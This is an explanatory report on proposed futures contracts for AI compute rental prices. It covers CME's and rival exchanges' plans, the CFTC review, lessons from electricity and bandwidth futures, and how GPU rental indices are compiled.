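# Could futures markets for compute inform AI forecasting and oversight?

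## Compute futures: what they are and where they stand

Compute futures are contracts whose payout depends on the rental price of the chips that train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models. Several exchanges want to list them in the United States, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures markets there, has been reviewing the first two. Compute futures are mainly for commercial use. Companies that rent chips could use the contracts to protect themselves against rising prices, and companies that own chips and rent them out could protect themselves against falling prices.

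Compute futures might have a second use. A futures market produces a price for each of many months ahead, and anyone can see those prices without trading. The CFTC's *Request for Comment on the Listing of Compute Derivatives Contracts* (2026) suggested that trading in these contracts could pool what different investors know about where the AI economy is heading, and make it public. If so, people who forecast AI progress or oversee the companies behind it would gain daily prices set by traders who lose money when they are wrong.

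### Compute and how companies buy it

"Compute" is processing power. In AI it mostly means time on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips originally designed for drawing images that are also well suited to the arithmetic inside AI models. The usual unit is the GPU-hour, one hour's use of one chip of a stated model. An hour on one chip model can be worth much more than an hour on another, so Nvidia's H100 and its successor, the B200, are different goods with different prices. The rent on older chips tends to fall as better ones arrive.

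The sums involved are large and poorly measured. In a July 2026 paper cited by the CFTC, *(Early) AI Compute Asset Pricing*, Federico Bandi estimates that the AI compute installed by the end of 2025 yields services worth between $430 billion and $1.3 trillion a year, or 1.4 to 4.0 per cent of US GDP.

Companies get compute in several ways, and only some of them produce a price that outsiders can see. The largest users own their chips. Hyperscalers, the few very large cloud companies that own most AI data centres, pay no rent when they run their own models on their own hardware. Other users reserve capacity under long private contracts. Nexithon Technologies' *Compute Desk Wants to Give GPU Hours a Price Tape* (2026), a post on an investor's blog, describes the dominant form of deal as a multi-year commitment in which the buyer commits to capacity years ahead without knowing how much it will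 need, and the seller and its lenders carry the risk that the buyer will not pay. According to Axios' *Wall Street wants to trade AI compute like oil* (2026), AI companies have so far tried to lock in both supply and price through such agreements.

At the other end of the scale, customers can rent on demand, paying by the hour and stopping at any time. Cloud companies also rent out spare chips at a discount, called spot capacity, which they may take back at short notice. "Spot" has a different meaning in futures markets, where the spot price is the price for use now or very soon. Neoclouds, companies that mainly rent out AI chips, do much of the on-demand business.

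The CFTC's preliminary understanding is that private agreements account for most of the economic value in this market, and that the parties seldom disclose the terms. Public prices therefore come from the smaller, more flexible part of the market, which CME's planned contracts draw on.

### How a futures contract works

A futures contract is a standard agreement, traded on an exchange, that fixes a price today for something at a later date. Airlines use futures to fix the price of jet fuel, and manufacturers use them for metals. If the price rises, the buyer of the contract gains and the seller loses the same amount. The reverse happens if it falls.

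The buyer and seller of a futures contract each start by depositing only a fraction of its value, called margin, with a clearing house, which steps between them and guarantees the deal to both. At the end of every trading day, the clearing house moves money from the side that lost to the side that gained, and anyone whose deposit runs low has to top it up. Traders can leave at any time by making the opposite trade. These arrangements let strangers trade with each other and let a trader with a new opinion act on it at once with little money up front. That is part of why economists look to futures for price discovery, the process by which trading turns scattered information into a public price.

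Some futures contracts, including some for grain and metals, require the seller to deliver the goods at expiry. Others settle in cash instead, with the loser paying the gainer the difference between the agreed price and a published one. The CFTC expects most compute contracts to settle in cash at first because delivering compute poses infrastructure difficulties. The published price for compute comes from a rental index, an average of chip rental prices that a data company compiles.

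Compute futures markets have two kinds of trader: hedgers, who use contracts to reduce a risk their business already carries, and speculators, who take on price risk in the hope of profit. According to EconoTimes' *Hyperliquid Policy Center Urges CFTC to Permit AI Compute Futures* (2026), the center told the CFTC that hedgers face opposite risks. Data centre operators and their lenders lose when rental rates fall, while AI developers and the firms that run models for customers lose when the price of using a model rises. These two groups of hedgers could trade with each other, but they rarely want the same amount for the same month, so speculators take the other side of the unmatched trades.

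### The contracts that CME plans

CME Group, which runs four US futures exchanges, has the most advanced plan. It would list one contract for the H100 chip and one for the B200 under the rules of NYMEX, one of its exchanges. Both would settle against daily indices from Silicon Data, a price-data firm backed by the trading company DRW. Each index measures the hourly cost of renting the chip on demand from neoclouds, excluding hyperscalers.

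According to CME Group's *Compute Futures* product page, one contract covers 730 GPU-hours, equivalent to one chip running continuously for an average month. The smallest price movement, or tick, is one cent per GPU-hour, or $7.30 per contract. Contracts settle in cash and would be available for each month up to 36 months ahead. Their prices would form a forward curve, a series of prices for successive months, extending further ahead than most public figures about AI that are backed by money.

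CME's product page gives no rule for turning the daily index into a final settlement price. The contract could, for example, settle on the index for a single day or on its average over the contract month. A firm that rents chips throughout a month pays roughly the month's average, so a contract that settled on one day's value could pay out too much or too little if prices jumped that day.

This example uses invented prices to show how a firm can hedge with the contract. Suppose a firm will need 100 H100 chips for one month next year and plans to rent them on demand. The futures price for that month is $2.50 per GPU-hour, and the firm buys 100 contracts, which together cover 73,000 GPU-hours. If the futures price rises by three cents the next day, the clearing house credits the firm $2,190 and takes the same amount from the sellers. When the month arrives, chips are scarce and the index settles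 at $3.00. The firm has gained $0.50 on each of the 73,000 GPU-hours, or $36,500 in total. Renting the chips at $3.00 costs $219,000, so after the gain the firm has paid $182,500, or $2.50 an hour, which is the futures price at which it bought the contracts.

If the index had instead settled at $2.00, the firm would have paid $146,000 in rent and lost $36,500 on its contracts, for the same total of $182,500. The firm gave up the chance to benefit from lower prices in exchange for knowing its costs in advance.

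Real hedges are less exact. If the firm's own supplier charges $3.20 in a month when the index settles at $3.00, the contracts still pay $36,500, but the rent is $233,600 and the firm ends up paying $2.70 an hour. Finance Magnates' *CFTC Plans AI Compute Derivatives Consultation as CME Targets October 5* notes that GPU capacity differs by chip, location and contract terms, and that a hedge can fail to offset a customer's costs if its index does not follow the capacity the customer uses. A company that buys most of its compute under a three-year private contract has less reason to trade, because its costs may move very little with an on-demand index. Cash settlement also gives the firm only money when prices rise, so it does not guarantee access to chips.

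### Rival plans

CME has competition, most of it from partnerships between an exchange and a young company that compiles compute prices.

Intercontinental Exchange (ICE), another large exchange operator, has plans with two partners, Ornn and NativX. Ornn, a start-up that publishes its own price index, set out the commercial case for the whole field in a statement carried by Markets Media. In its account, reliable price data comes first, followed by price discovery, the transfer of risk to those who want it, and finally a better allocation of capacity.

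Nodal Exchange plans futures with Compute Desk, which has just raised $45 million (Shen, 2026, *Compute pricing startup raises $45M Lightspeed-led seed*). Compute Desk builds its indices from the invoices of completed deals. It is also developing a system to test and grade clusters of chips, so that contracts could settle by delivery of working compute rather than only in cash. Nexithon Technologies is cautious about physical delivery. One of Compute Desk's investors says physical settlement is already happening, but Compute Desk reissued its press release on the day of publication and removed third-party references from the passage on physical settlement.

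Architect Financial plans perpetual futures, which never expire. Instead of a final settlement, buyers and sellers make regular funding payments to each other, which pull the contract's price towards the index. A perpetual suits a company with a continuing cost, since the company doesn't have to replace an expiring contract every month. It is less useful to a forecaster because it has a single price, while dated contracts have a price for each expiry date. Architect is also working with Compute Desk on a market where traders could exchange a futures position for the underlying compute. A newer company, Liquid Compute, has raised $15 million towards a regulated market, according to *Liquid Compute raises $15 million to build regulated AI compute trading market* (Sunil, 2026).

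Kalshi, a US exchange, already lists event contracts on compute prices. An event contract pays a fixed sum if a specified event occurs, such as a price finishing above a given level, and nothing otherwise. It is a crude hedge because the payout does not grow with the size of the price rise, but its price gives some indication of what traders expect.

### The regulator's review

CME Group (2026) announced on 12 May 2026 that it planned to launch compute futures "later this year" if the regulator agreed. On 11 August it set the launch for 5 October (CME Group, 2026). In that release, the company said the futures would let AI developers and hyperscalers lock in costs and would provide "a window into future AI spending".

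Under US law, an exchange can list a new contract by certifying to the CFTC that the contract meets the rules or by asking for the agency's approval. Either way, the exchange may list only contracts that are not readily open to manipulation. For a cash-settled contract, meeting that test depends largely on the quality of the settlement price. Exchanges list many new contracts with little public notice, but for compute the CFTC issued its request for comment on 19 August, eight days after CME named its launch date. It gave the public until 20 October to reply, two weeks after the planned launch.

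The CFTC's document links compute futures to the White House's aim of winning the AI race and describes compute as scarce and costly to build, but it also raises preliminary doubts about the market for the chips themselves. Prices form mostly in private deals and vary widely by provider, region and type of contract, and a few dominant companies may have enough power to move them. The CFTC tentatively thinks compute may not yet have the qualities of a commodity that supports futures, such as interchangeable units and a market liquid enough for people to trade large amounts without moving the price.

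The CFTC's request asks about four topics. The first is the size and behaviour of the rental market, including how much business takes place at public prices. The CFTC also asks whether it should allow a contract to settle against data that it cannot observe or check. The second topic is manipulation, for instance by a provider that changes its posted rates. The third is customer protection, especially for private individuals, and the fourth is whether perpetual contracts bring risks of their own. *Great Question. Let’s Break It Down*, by Larsen, Littman and colleagues (2026) at the law firm Willkie Farr & Gallagher, stressed that the request proposes no new rules.

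CME's chief executive, Terrence Duffy, objected within days, questioning the long review of CME's contracts when Kalshi already offered a similar product (Bautzer, 2026, *CFTC accused of ‘double standards’ on compute futures*). The agency's published concerns are about whether these particular contracts can meet the ordinary tests, and the delay does not seem to come from hostility at the top. Its chairman, Michael Selig, said that a new "gold standard" commodity market would power the intelligence economy (Kutler, 2026, *Can’t Get Enough ‘Compute’?*), and he had voted for the request.

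The October launch did not happen. The Information's *Wall Street’s GPU Futures Push Stalls at the CFTC* reported in advance that CME would not have approval in time. The CFTC was reviewing CME's two contracts separately from its general consultation, and EconoTimes reported that the agency extended this review to 9 November, citing "novel or complex issues" and the unfinished consultation. In late October, Duffy still hoped for approval "sooner rather than later" (Basar, 2026, *CME on Track for Record Year*).

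The consultation drew more than 100 responses (Srinivasan, 2026, *CFTC weighs approach to compute derivatives as AI economy expands*). Among supporters, for example, Ornn asked the CFTC to apply existing law in a flexible, principles-based way (Lai, 2026, *Ornn AI calls for existing CFTC framework to regulate compute derivatives*). The Hyperliquid Policy Center wanted the agency to allow dated and perpetual contracts and more than one settlement index, with limits on position size and borrowing.

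No decision was reported by 9 November, and in mid-November CME Group's product page still listed the contracts as pending regulatory review. On 18 November *Compute Desk raises $45m to build clearing infrastructure for compute futures* (Srinivasan, 2026) described Nodal and Architect as still seeking approval, and on 23 November Nexithon Technologies said the same of Nodal, Architect and Liquid Compute. No approval had been reported by early December 2026. No compute futures contract trades on a regulated US exchange, so volume and open interest (the number of contracts outstanding) are both zero. Kalshi's event contracts are the only related product that trades on such an exchange.

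### From a price to information about AI

There are no futures prices to examine yet, so the claim that they would be informative rests on an argument, which the CFTC takes from Bandi's paper. The market for compute sits between the companies that build data centres and the companies that build and run models, so its price should carry information about both. The price reflects the cost of chips, energy and construction, as well as how much people will pay to train and use AI, which depends in the end on how productive AI is and how widely people adopt it. Futures would add prices for later dates, and traders with different knowledge would each push those prices towards what they know.

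Suppose the price of a B200 GPU-hour for delivery eighteen months ahead rises from $2.50 to $3.00 in one afternoon. An official who follows AI concludes that well-informed people now expect much stronger demand for AI, perhaps because models are about to improve. That conclusion is safe only if five conditions hold, at least roughly.

1. The market has to last and to be active. If only a handful of contracts change hands in that distant month, one impatient buyer could cause the whole movement. An active market needs hedgers who keep coming back, and the habit of buying compute through long private contracts may keep them away.

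2. The settlement price has to be sound. Traders in a cash-settled contract are forecasting the index, whatever the index measures. If it misses most of the rental market, or if a provider can push it up, then the rise to $3.00 may be an accurate forecast of a misleading number.

3. The futures price has to predict later rental prices. Futures prices can contain a risk premium, a gap between the futures price and the spot price that traders expect, which whoever wants to be rid of the risk pays. A rush of AI companies seeking protection could lift the price to $3.00 while traders as a whole still expected $2.70.

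4. Traders have to know something about AI. A price can combine only the knowledge that people bring to it. The employees of AI companies who have seen the next model may be unable or unwilling to trade on that knowledge, and if everyone else is working from the same news reports as the official, the price will tell the official little that is new.

5. Rental prices have to say something about AI demand and capability. An expected shortage of chips or electricity would raise the price of a GPU-hour just as an expected surge of customers would. Even a rise that does come from customers could mean that models have become more capable, or only that more people are using the ones they already have.

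## Whether the market would last: electricity and bandwidth

Most new futures contracts fail. Emm, Gay and colleagues (2022), in *The Global Market for Exchange-Traded Derivatives*, followed 5,715 futures and options contracts that exchanges around the world introduced between February 2002 and June 2021. They counted a contract as failed once it had permanently stopped trading. Of these contracts, 21 per cent failed within a year and 48 per cent within five years. By the end of the period 68 per cent had failed, including 75 per cent of energy contracts and 77 per cent of contracts on North American exchanges.

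Those averages are only a rough guide to compute. Exchanges introduced some of the contracts shortly before the study ended, so more of them will have failed since, and the study counts a contract as alive even if it trades only a few times a month. But North American exchanges launched 1,379 of the energy contracts, and many of these were probably small variations on existing products that nobody expected much from. Gorham and Kundu's *A Half-Century of Product Innovation and Competition at U.S. Futures Exchanges* found that new kinds of product generally do better than imitations and variations. It also describes an earlier study by William Silber, in which only about a quarter of the 130 contracts that US exchanges launched between 1960 and 1977 reached 10,000 trades a year by their third year. According to CME Group's *The Key to a Successful Futures Contract*, most launches either have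 limited success or fail.

For a forecaster, a contract that barely trades can be worse than no contract. The exchange still publishes a daily settlement price for every open contract month, even if no one traded it, and in a table that price looks the same as one based on thousands of trades.

Several researchers judge whether a futures contract has survived by a rule the *Wall Street Journal* once used to decide which futures to print in its tables: at least 1,000 contracts traded a day and open interest of at least 5,000. At the invented price of $2.50 per GPU-hour used earlier, 5,000 of CME's planned contracts would be worth about $9 million, tiny beside a market that Bandi values in the hundreds of billions. Spread evenly over 36 monthly expiries, they would come to 139 contracts per expiry, or one month's use of 139 chips. A compute contract could meet both thresholds and still have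 almost nobody trading the later months.

### What a contract needs to survive

The standard works on why futures contracts succeed or fail are Carlton (1984), *Futures markets*, and Black (1986), *Success and failure of futures contracts*. The CFTC cites Carlton in its doubts about compute. Later writers have turned the findings of both works into checklists, which differ in detail but share five conditions: an uncertain price, a large and competitive spot market, a standard unit, hedgers on both sides, and no good substitute.

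People will pay to lock in a price only if it is uncertain. *Contract Market Viability* (Rausser and Bryant, 2004) distinguishes uncertainty from variability, since a price that moves a lot but predictably gives nobody a reason to trade. It cites a futures contract on US consumer prices that did badly in the 1980s, partly because inflation had become easier to predict.

A futures market needs a spot market with many independent firms and enough risk to trade. Vertical integration, where one company owns several stages of production, removes potential hedgers, because a company that sells to itself doesn't care about the price in between. Concentration also makes a price easier to manipulate. In *Success and Failure of Agricultural Futures Contracts*, Brorsen and Fofana (2001) asked experts to rate farm commodities on several qualities. The rating for how active the cash market was perfectly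 predicted which commodities had futures, though the experts presumably knew which ones did, and that may have influenced their ratings.

Traders need a standard unit so they know what they are buying without inspecting it. The unit also has to resemble what hedgers use. Rausser and Bryant mention a mortgage contract in Chicago that lost out to a competing contract that better matched hedgers' needs.

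A futures market needs both buyers and sellers who want to hedge. In 1978 the New York Mercantile Exchange (NYMEX), now part of CME, introduced one futures contract on heating oil and another on No. 6 fuel oil, a heavy grade that power companies burned. Heating oil trading grew from 25,910 contracts that year to more than 932,000 in 1980 and 9.6 million in 2000. The No. 6 contract failed. Power companies were the main buyers of that fuel, and their regulated tariffs let them pass higher fuel costs on to customers, so they didn't need to hedge.

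Finally, a futures contract must have no good substitute. Carlton found that a rye contract in Chicago failed because traders could hedge well enough with other grain futures. Similarly, NYMEX's natural gas contract for delivery at Henry Hub in Louisiana was a great success. Its contracts for gas from west Texas and Alberta failed, according to an article from the IAEE, an association of energy economists. Gas users in those places probably preferred an imperfect hedge in a busy market to an exact one in a quiet market.

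Contracts can fail even when they look sound on all these counts. In early 2010 CME launched futures on distillers' dried grains, an animal feed left over from making ethanol, after firms in the trade had shown interest. The market was inactive four months later, according to *Revisiting the determinants of futures contracts success*. The supportive letters the CFTC has received about compute should therefore inspire less confidence.

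### Electricity in the American West

Electricity is the closest precedent for compute because neither can be stored. The owner of an idle power station or chip cannot sell the lost hours later. The CFTC's request for comment cites electricity as an earlier case of this kind. Some electricity futures contracts stopped trading within six years, while others have lasted for decades.

NYMEX began trading electricity futures on 29 March 1996 with two contracts, one for power delivered at the California-Oregon border and one for power delivered at the Palo Verde switchyard in Arizona. Each covered 736 megawatt-hours, which the seller had to deliver at a steady two megawatts during the 16 busiest hours of the day over one month (*CFTC Approves NYMEX Futures Contracts*, Public Utilities Fortnightly, 1996). The launch came early in the development of US electricity trading, which *Is there a future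 for electricity futures?*, a conference paper, describes as still in its infancy. The federal order that made utilities open their power lines to competitors followed the first contracts by nearly four weeks.

For a few years electricity futures seemed to be succeeding. NYMEX added contracts for delivery in the Midwest, the South and the mid-Atlantic states, and exchanges in Chicago and Minneapolis launched their own. In 1998 an industry association predicted that electricity would eventually support more than a trillion dollars of futures trading. Trading grew quickly into early 2000. In the last quarter of that year it almost stopped, and in February 2002 NYMEX decided to delist all its electricity futures for lack of trading.

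NYMEX's other energy business was booming at the time. Its energy futures averaged 467,042 contracts a day in the first half of 2002, nearly all of them in oil and gas, according to *Use of Financial Derivatives Grows Rapidly in U.S. Oil and Gas Markets* (2003), a press release from EIA, the US government's energy statistics agency. So the exchange knew how to run an energy contract, and traders were still willing to take on energy risk.

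Electricity prices were also uncertain enough to support a futures market. In June 1998, Midwest prices briefly rose from an average of about $25 per megawatt-hour to more than $7,500. But the underlying power market was weak. Local utilities still owned the power stations and the lines, which could carry little power between regions. More than 100 trading hubs published no current price. Most customers paid regulated tariffs that did not move with the wholesale price, so the firms serving them had less reason to hedge than heating oil traders did. Firms that did want protection could sign private forward contracts tailored to the place and hours they needed.

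California's crisis then hit the central market for the two original contracts. The state's new wholesale market broke down in 2000 and 2001, some traders manipulated prices, and one of the state's largest utilities went bankrupt. Traders had strong reasons to hedge but few solvent partners to hedge with. Exchange trading had dried up a year before Enron, the energy company that dominated private power trading, filed for bankruptcy in December 2001, though Enron is sometimes blamed for the end of electricity futures.

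### Why Nord Pool and PJM lasted

Norway opened its power market to competition in 1991, and an exchange for forward trading followed in 1993. Sweden joined in 1996, and the exchange became Nord Pool. Its main market was a daily auction for each hour of the next day. Generators offered power, retailers and factories bid for it, and the auction produced a "system price", the price that would have balanced all the bids and offers in the region if there were no congestion on the lines between areas. Futures settled in cash against that price, so nobody had to arrange delivery. Both sellers and buyers had reason to hedge, since hydroelectric producers wanted to fix their income before they knew how much rain would fall, and retailers wanted to fix their costs. In the market's best years, its contracts covered several times as much power as the region consumed.

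In the United States the equivalent is PJM, the company that runs the grid across Pennsylvania, New Jersey, Maryland and neighbouring states. It owns no power stations. Generators tell it what they will charge, and it uses software to find the cheapest combination that the lines can carry. The same calculation gives a price for each of some 2,000 points on the grid, reflecting the cost of supplying a little more power there. PJM then bills buyers and pays generators at those prices.

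A grid operator of this kind solves several problems for a futures exchange. Its price reflects all the power that flows through the grid. The operator gains nothing from a high or low price, and a market monitor looks for abuse. Buyers and sellers trade power at this price, so a trader cannot alter it by giving a false answer to a survey.

The evidence that the operator was important is good but not conclusive. The contracts NYMEX delisted in 2002 included one for PJM, which Mondo Visione's *NYMEX Board Votes To List Electricity Contracts For Daytime Electronic Trading Session* describes as based on delivery at PJM's western hub. NYMEX later listed cash-settled contracts on the operator's published price, and these succeeded. Energy Risk's *Nymex ends open-outcry trading of PJM monthly power futures* mentions weekly and daily versions as well as the monthly one. Cash settlement probably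 helped, but PJM also took in several large utilities in 2004 and 2005, which brought more firms to its hubs.

In October 2023 NYMEX delisted eight contracts on power at Palo Verde and Mid-Columbia, a hub in the north-west, because nobody held a position in any of them (CME Group, *Delisting of Eight (8) Electricity Futures Contracts*, 2023). Futures for the same two hubs still trade on a rival exchange, ICE, where they settle against an index of private trades. A grid operator's price therefore helps a futures market greatly but isn't necessary. Compute futures will also have to rely on indices, because compute has no equivalent of PJM.

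Even in the Nordic market, trading has thinned because futures on the system price have become a poorer hedge for firms that pay local prices. Local prices have moved further from the system price as transmission lines have become congested.

### The 2018 default at Nasdaq Clearing

In September 2018, Einar Aas, a Norwegian trading with his own money, showed how dangerous a large position can be in such a market. Nasdaq had taken over the Nordic power futures by then, and its clearing house guaranteed them. Aas had bet that the gap between Nordic and German power prices would narrow. Because the two prices usually moved together, the clearing house required less margin than it would have for two unrelated bets.

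On 10 September the gap widened by about 17 times its normal daily movement. Forecasts of rain pushed Nordic prices down, while more expensive carbon permits pushed German prices up. Aas could not pay the extra margin. Nasdaq Clearing declared him in default the next day and auctioned his position to a small group of other members. Few firms could take on such a large position at short notice, and the sale left a loss of €114 million beyond what Aas's deposit covered. Nasdaq covered €7 million. The other €107 million came from a fund that all the members paid into, and used up about two-thirds of it. The members then had to refill the fund, including firms that had never traded with Aas.

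Traders in a compute market would face much the same temptation. A trader could buy B200 futures and sell H100 futures, expecting the two rents to move together, and then lose on both sides when a new chip or a burst of demand pushed them apart. If the contract were thinly traded, others might take over the position only at a very unfavorable price. CME clears very large markets in other products, so its clearing house could probably absorb the loss. But the contract itself would suffer as clearing members learned that they were insuring bets they could not see. The CFTC has asked what safeguards would keep thin trading from causing runaway price movements, and how it should judge whether position limits are needed.

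### Bandwidth

Bandwidth, the capacity of a communications line, is the less encouraging precedent. Like compute, it is lost if unused, comes from expensive equipment that each new generation undercuts on price, and is mostly sold through private contracts.

Enron began trading bandwidth in 1999. It had made its name by turning natural gas and electricity into commodities traded in standard lots, and it set out to do the same for data lines. Its basic product was one month's use of a line of fixed capacity between two named cities. The first deal, that December, was with the telecoms company Global Crossing, for capacity between New York and Los Angeles. Other energy traders, including Williams, Dynegy and El Paso, followed, and online marketplaces such as RateXchange and Band-X tried to bring buyers and sellers together. Enron relied on "pooling points", sites in large cities where different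 companies' networks could connect, to deliver the capacity it sold.

The bandwidth market had very few trades. Enron made hundreds of bandwidth deals in 2000, while its online platform handled more than half a million transactions across all commodities. By the middle of 2001 Enron was cutting back the business, and the market did not survive the company's bankruptcy that December. *AI Token Futures Market* (Xing, 2026), which compares AI with earlier commodities, lists electricity and carbon permits as having mature futures markets and bandwidth as having none.

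Falling prices were a large part of why the bandwidth market failed. Telecoms companies had laid far more fibre than their customers needed, and the price of a line between big cities dropped steeply. Buyers who expected prices to keep falling had no reason to fix a price in advance, so almost everyone who wanted protection was a seller. Speculators also expected prices to fall, so they had little reason to take the other side of those trades.

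The carriers that owned most of the lines had little interest in helping. A standard product would have made their lines interchangeable and let customers compare prices that the carriers kept private. Connecting to a rival's network could take weeks. Enron's pooling points were meant to fix this, but a carrier that used them was depending on a competitor. Without a clearing house, each side also had to trust the other to still be in business when the delivery month came, and many carriers were deep in debt. Global Crossing went bankrupt in January 2002 and WorldCom, one of the largest, that July.

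Some of the trouble was specific to Enron. As a dealer, it was a party to much of the trading, so its failure removed the market's main buyer and seller in a single day. It had also reported broadband profits it had not earned, which probably encouraged rivals to enter a business with few customers.

Enron was also a dominant dealer in natural gas, but gas trading continued without it, and NYMEX volumes were heavy in the first half of 2002, just after the bankruptcy. Gas had an exchange with a clearing house, many other dealers, and firms that needed to hedge every winter. Enron's collapse explains when bandwidth trading ended, but the falling prices and the carriers' reluctance would very likely have ended it anyway. The market was too small and brief to measure how much each cause contributed.

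### How compute measures up

The table compares the two failures with the electricity markets that lasted and with compute in late 2026. The entries are judgements, and the ones for compute are the least certain.

| Condition | Western US power, 1996–2002 | Nord Pool and PJM | Bandwidth, 1999–2001 | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain price | Yes | Yes | Weak: mostly a steady fall | Probably |
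| Large, competitive spot market | Large, but local monopolies | Yes | Few carriers, private deals | Large, but concentrated and mostly private |
| Standard unit | Yes, at a given hub | Yes, with one published price | On paper | Partly, and each chip ages |
| Hedgers on both sides | Weak | Yes | Mostly sellers | Yes, in unequal numbers |
| No good substitute | No: private forwards | Mostly | No: long leases | No: long private contracts |

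Compute seems to meet the condition of price uncertainty better than bandwidth did. Xing applies Black's conditions to a related product, futures on tokens, the small pieces of text by which AI companies measure and charge for a model's work. He considers the volatility condition only partly met because token prices had mostly fallen. A million tokens from a model of GPT-4's standard cost about $60 in early 2023 and less than $1.50 two years later. Chip rents also tend to fall, but how fast is hard to predict, and shortages can interrupt the decline. According to Xing, demand can jump within days of a popular application's release, while a new data centre takes 18 to 36 months to build. That gap gives both owners and renters a price risk to insure against.

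The compute market is large enough to support futures, but it may not be competitive enough. The CFTC worries about the pricing power of dominant firms, and Xing puts Nvidia's share of the high-end AI chip market above 80 per cent. The hyperscalers are as integrated as the old utilities were, since they run their own models on their own chips. CME therefore excludes hyperscalers from its settlement index and measures only neoclouds, where more sellers compete. This gives a cleaner price, but it ties the contract to a smaller part of the market, where rents may not follow what the largest buyers pay.

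The CFTC doubts that compute is yet fungible, standardised or liquid enough to support futures, and thinks a market would probably need common terms for things such as region and type of contract. Exchanges have responded mainly through the design of their products. CME would list a separate contract for each chip model, and Compute Desk is building tests to grade clusters, as grain inspectors grade wheat. History gives this approach some support. The CFTC's document quotes a 1982 Supreme Court opinion on how nineteenth-century exchanges made active trading possible by writing standard terms for quantity, quality and delivery. Grain became a uniform commodity partly because exchanges defined it as one. Ornn's request that the CFTC apply existing law flexibly is consistent with this history, since a regulator that insisted on a mature spot market first might wait a long time. But the 1996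 electricity contracts are a counterexample, because NYMEX lacked a working market and a well-drafted unit did not create one.

Chips become outdated in a way that wheat and electricity don't. A megawatt-hour in three years' time will be the same as one today. CME's contracts would run 36 months ahead, and Xing puts the gap between Nvidia's generations at 18 to 24 months, so the last months on the curve would price a chip that one or even two newer models had overtaken. The older chip may still be useful and widely rented, but new customers will mostly want its successor and hedgers will want to follow them, so exchanges would have to rebuild an active market every couple of years. Listing the H100 and B200 side by side is one way to prepare for that. Another is to base the contract on something that outlasts the hardware. Xing proposes a "standard inference token", and the CFTC mentions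 that a contract could refer to a volume of tokens, but models change at least as quickly as chips, and a token from a better model is worth more.

Compute has hedgers on both sides in principle, but sellers may outnumber buyers. Neoclouds will be exposed to falling rental prices for years, while many of the heaviest users have already fixed their costs or own their hardware. The most natural buyers are therefore smaller AI companies, which rent on demand but may not have cash to spare for margin. As with No. 6 fuel oil, buyers that can raise their own prices when compute gets more expensive have less need to hedge. Hyperscalers, if they traded at all, would more naturally be sellers, although CME has said they would use the contracts to lock in costs.

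The condition that compute meets least well is the absence of a substitute for futures. Xing marks it as met for tokens, arguing that no other hedging instruments exist. That is too generous for chips, because a long private contract fixes the price and also guarantees access to the hardware, which cash-settled futures cannot do. Private contracts are slow to negotiate and tie a company to one supplier for years, so there is room for something quicker. But firms in the electricity market also preferred private forwards whenever the exchange's contracts suited them badly.

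The exchanges may also be substitutes for each other. CME, ICE and Nodal all plan contracts, each with its own index, and Kalshi's contracts already trade. Gorham and Kundu found that the first exchange to list a product has an advantage, and that trading tends to collect in one place because everyone wants to trade where others do. This may explain some of CME's irritation at the CFTC's delay. Several of the planned contracts could therefore fail even if the market as a whole succeeded.

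Compute has two advantages over bandwidth. Cash settlement removes the need for a neutral delivery point, and a clearing house removes the dependence on one dealer's credit. Compute also has political support. The White House's 2025 plan for AI recommends improving the financial market for compute so that start-ups and academics can get access to computing power. Till (2015) argues in *Case Studies on the Success or Failure of Futures Contracts* that a contract needs public policy that is not too hostile, as well as commercial hedgers and a pool of speculators.

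Given the general record, the chance that any particular compute contract is still trading five years after its launch is probably no better than even. The chance that at least one survives should be higher, because several exchanges are trying and their designs differ. Trading in a surviving contract would most likely be concentrated in the nearest few expiry months, where a neocloud or a start-up can match a hedge to rents it is about to receive or pay. The months two or three years ahead, which an official would need in order to learn what traders expect of AI that far out, would be the most likely to have no trading.

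## Whether the settlement price can be trusted: indices and manipulation

The compute futures that CME, ICE and Nodal plan would all settle in cash against a rental index. If that index tracks the wrong part of the market, or if someone can manipulate it, the futures price will mislead forecasters even when trading is heavy and traders are well informed.

### How index makers collect prices

A rental price can be either the posted rate a provider advertises or the transaction price a customer paid.

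Silicon Data's H100 index, which CME would use, seems to rest mostly on posted rates. At the launch, Silicon Data (2025) reported using 3.5 million price points from rental platforms and adjusting them for differences in how providers configure an H100. According to an unofficial guide, *SDH100RT SDB200RT Silicon Index*, the company collects tens of thousands of listings a day from clouds, brokers and marketplaces, then filters out outliers. Silicon Data keeps separate indices for neoclouds and hyperscalers. The guide puts an H100 hour at about $2.60 from neoclouds and $7.40 from hyperscalers, so the choice of group greatly affects the price.

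Outsiders cannot easily check the calculation. According to AI CERTs, a certification company and a weak source for this, Silicon Data gives non-subscribers only the broad rules for weighting, keeps its list of providers private, and in December 2025 revised several months of past values. If that is right, the revisions matter to traders because an exchange does not normally adjust the payout on a contract that settled on the old figure.

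Ornn bases its index on transactions. Chowdhry (2026), in *Intercontinental Exchange and Ornn Launching Suite Of GPU Compute Futures Contracts*, reports that the companies describe it as the first compute index built exclusively from "printed" transactions, meaning completed deals that a venue has recorded. Compute Desk, whose index Nodal would use, also works from completed deals. A completed deal is better evidence than an advertisement because somebody paid the price. But there are fewer deals than advertisements, so a few unusual deals can swing an average.

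Other index makers combine sources. The *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* from SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and data centres, describes an hourly average of prices from hyperscalers, neoclouds and marketplaces, with hyperscalers weighted most heavily. For the H100, the average also includes the firm's own surveys of contract prices. The calculation rejects any input that jumps implausibly far in one step. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* describes another of the firm's indices, for one-year H100 contracts, which the firm builds by polling neoclouds and buyers and checks against actual deals, including some that it helps to arrange.

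The most detailed public rulebook is the *CF H100 Neo-Cloud GPU Compute Index* (2026), a draft from the London index company CF Benchmarks. It shows the choices that any index maker faces. The index would use hourly on-demand quotes for the H100 from 15 providers, excluding hyperscalers. Each quote would have equal weight, but no provider could account for more than 25 per cent of the total. The index would drop a provider if its average quote had moved by more than 33 per cent since its last accepted value, or differed from the median provider's by more than 60 per cent. If fewer than five providers remained, CF Benchmarks would republish the previous index value.

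Index makers also have to deal with region and contract length. CF Benchmarks takes only on-demand quotes and treats quotes from all regions the same. Compute Desk publishes separate indices for different regions and contract types, so it doesn't have to guess what a one-year deal in Virginia would have cost as a six-month deal in Europe. However, each index is then based on fewer deals.

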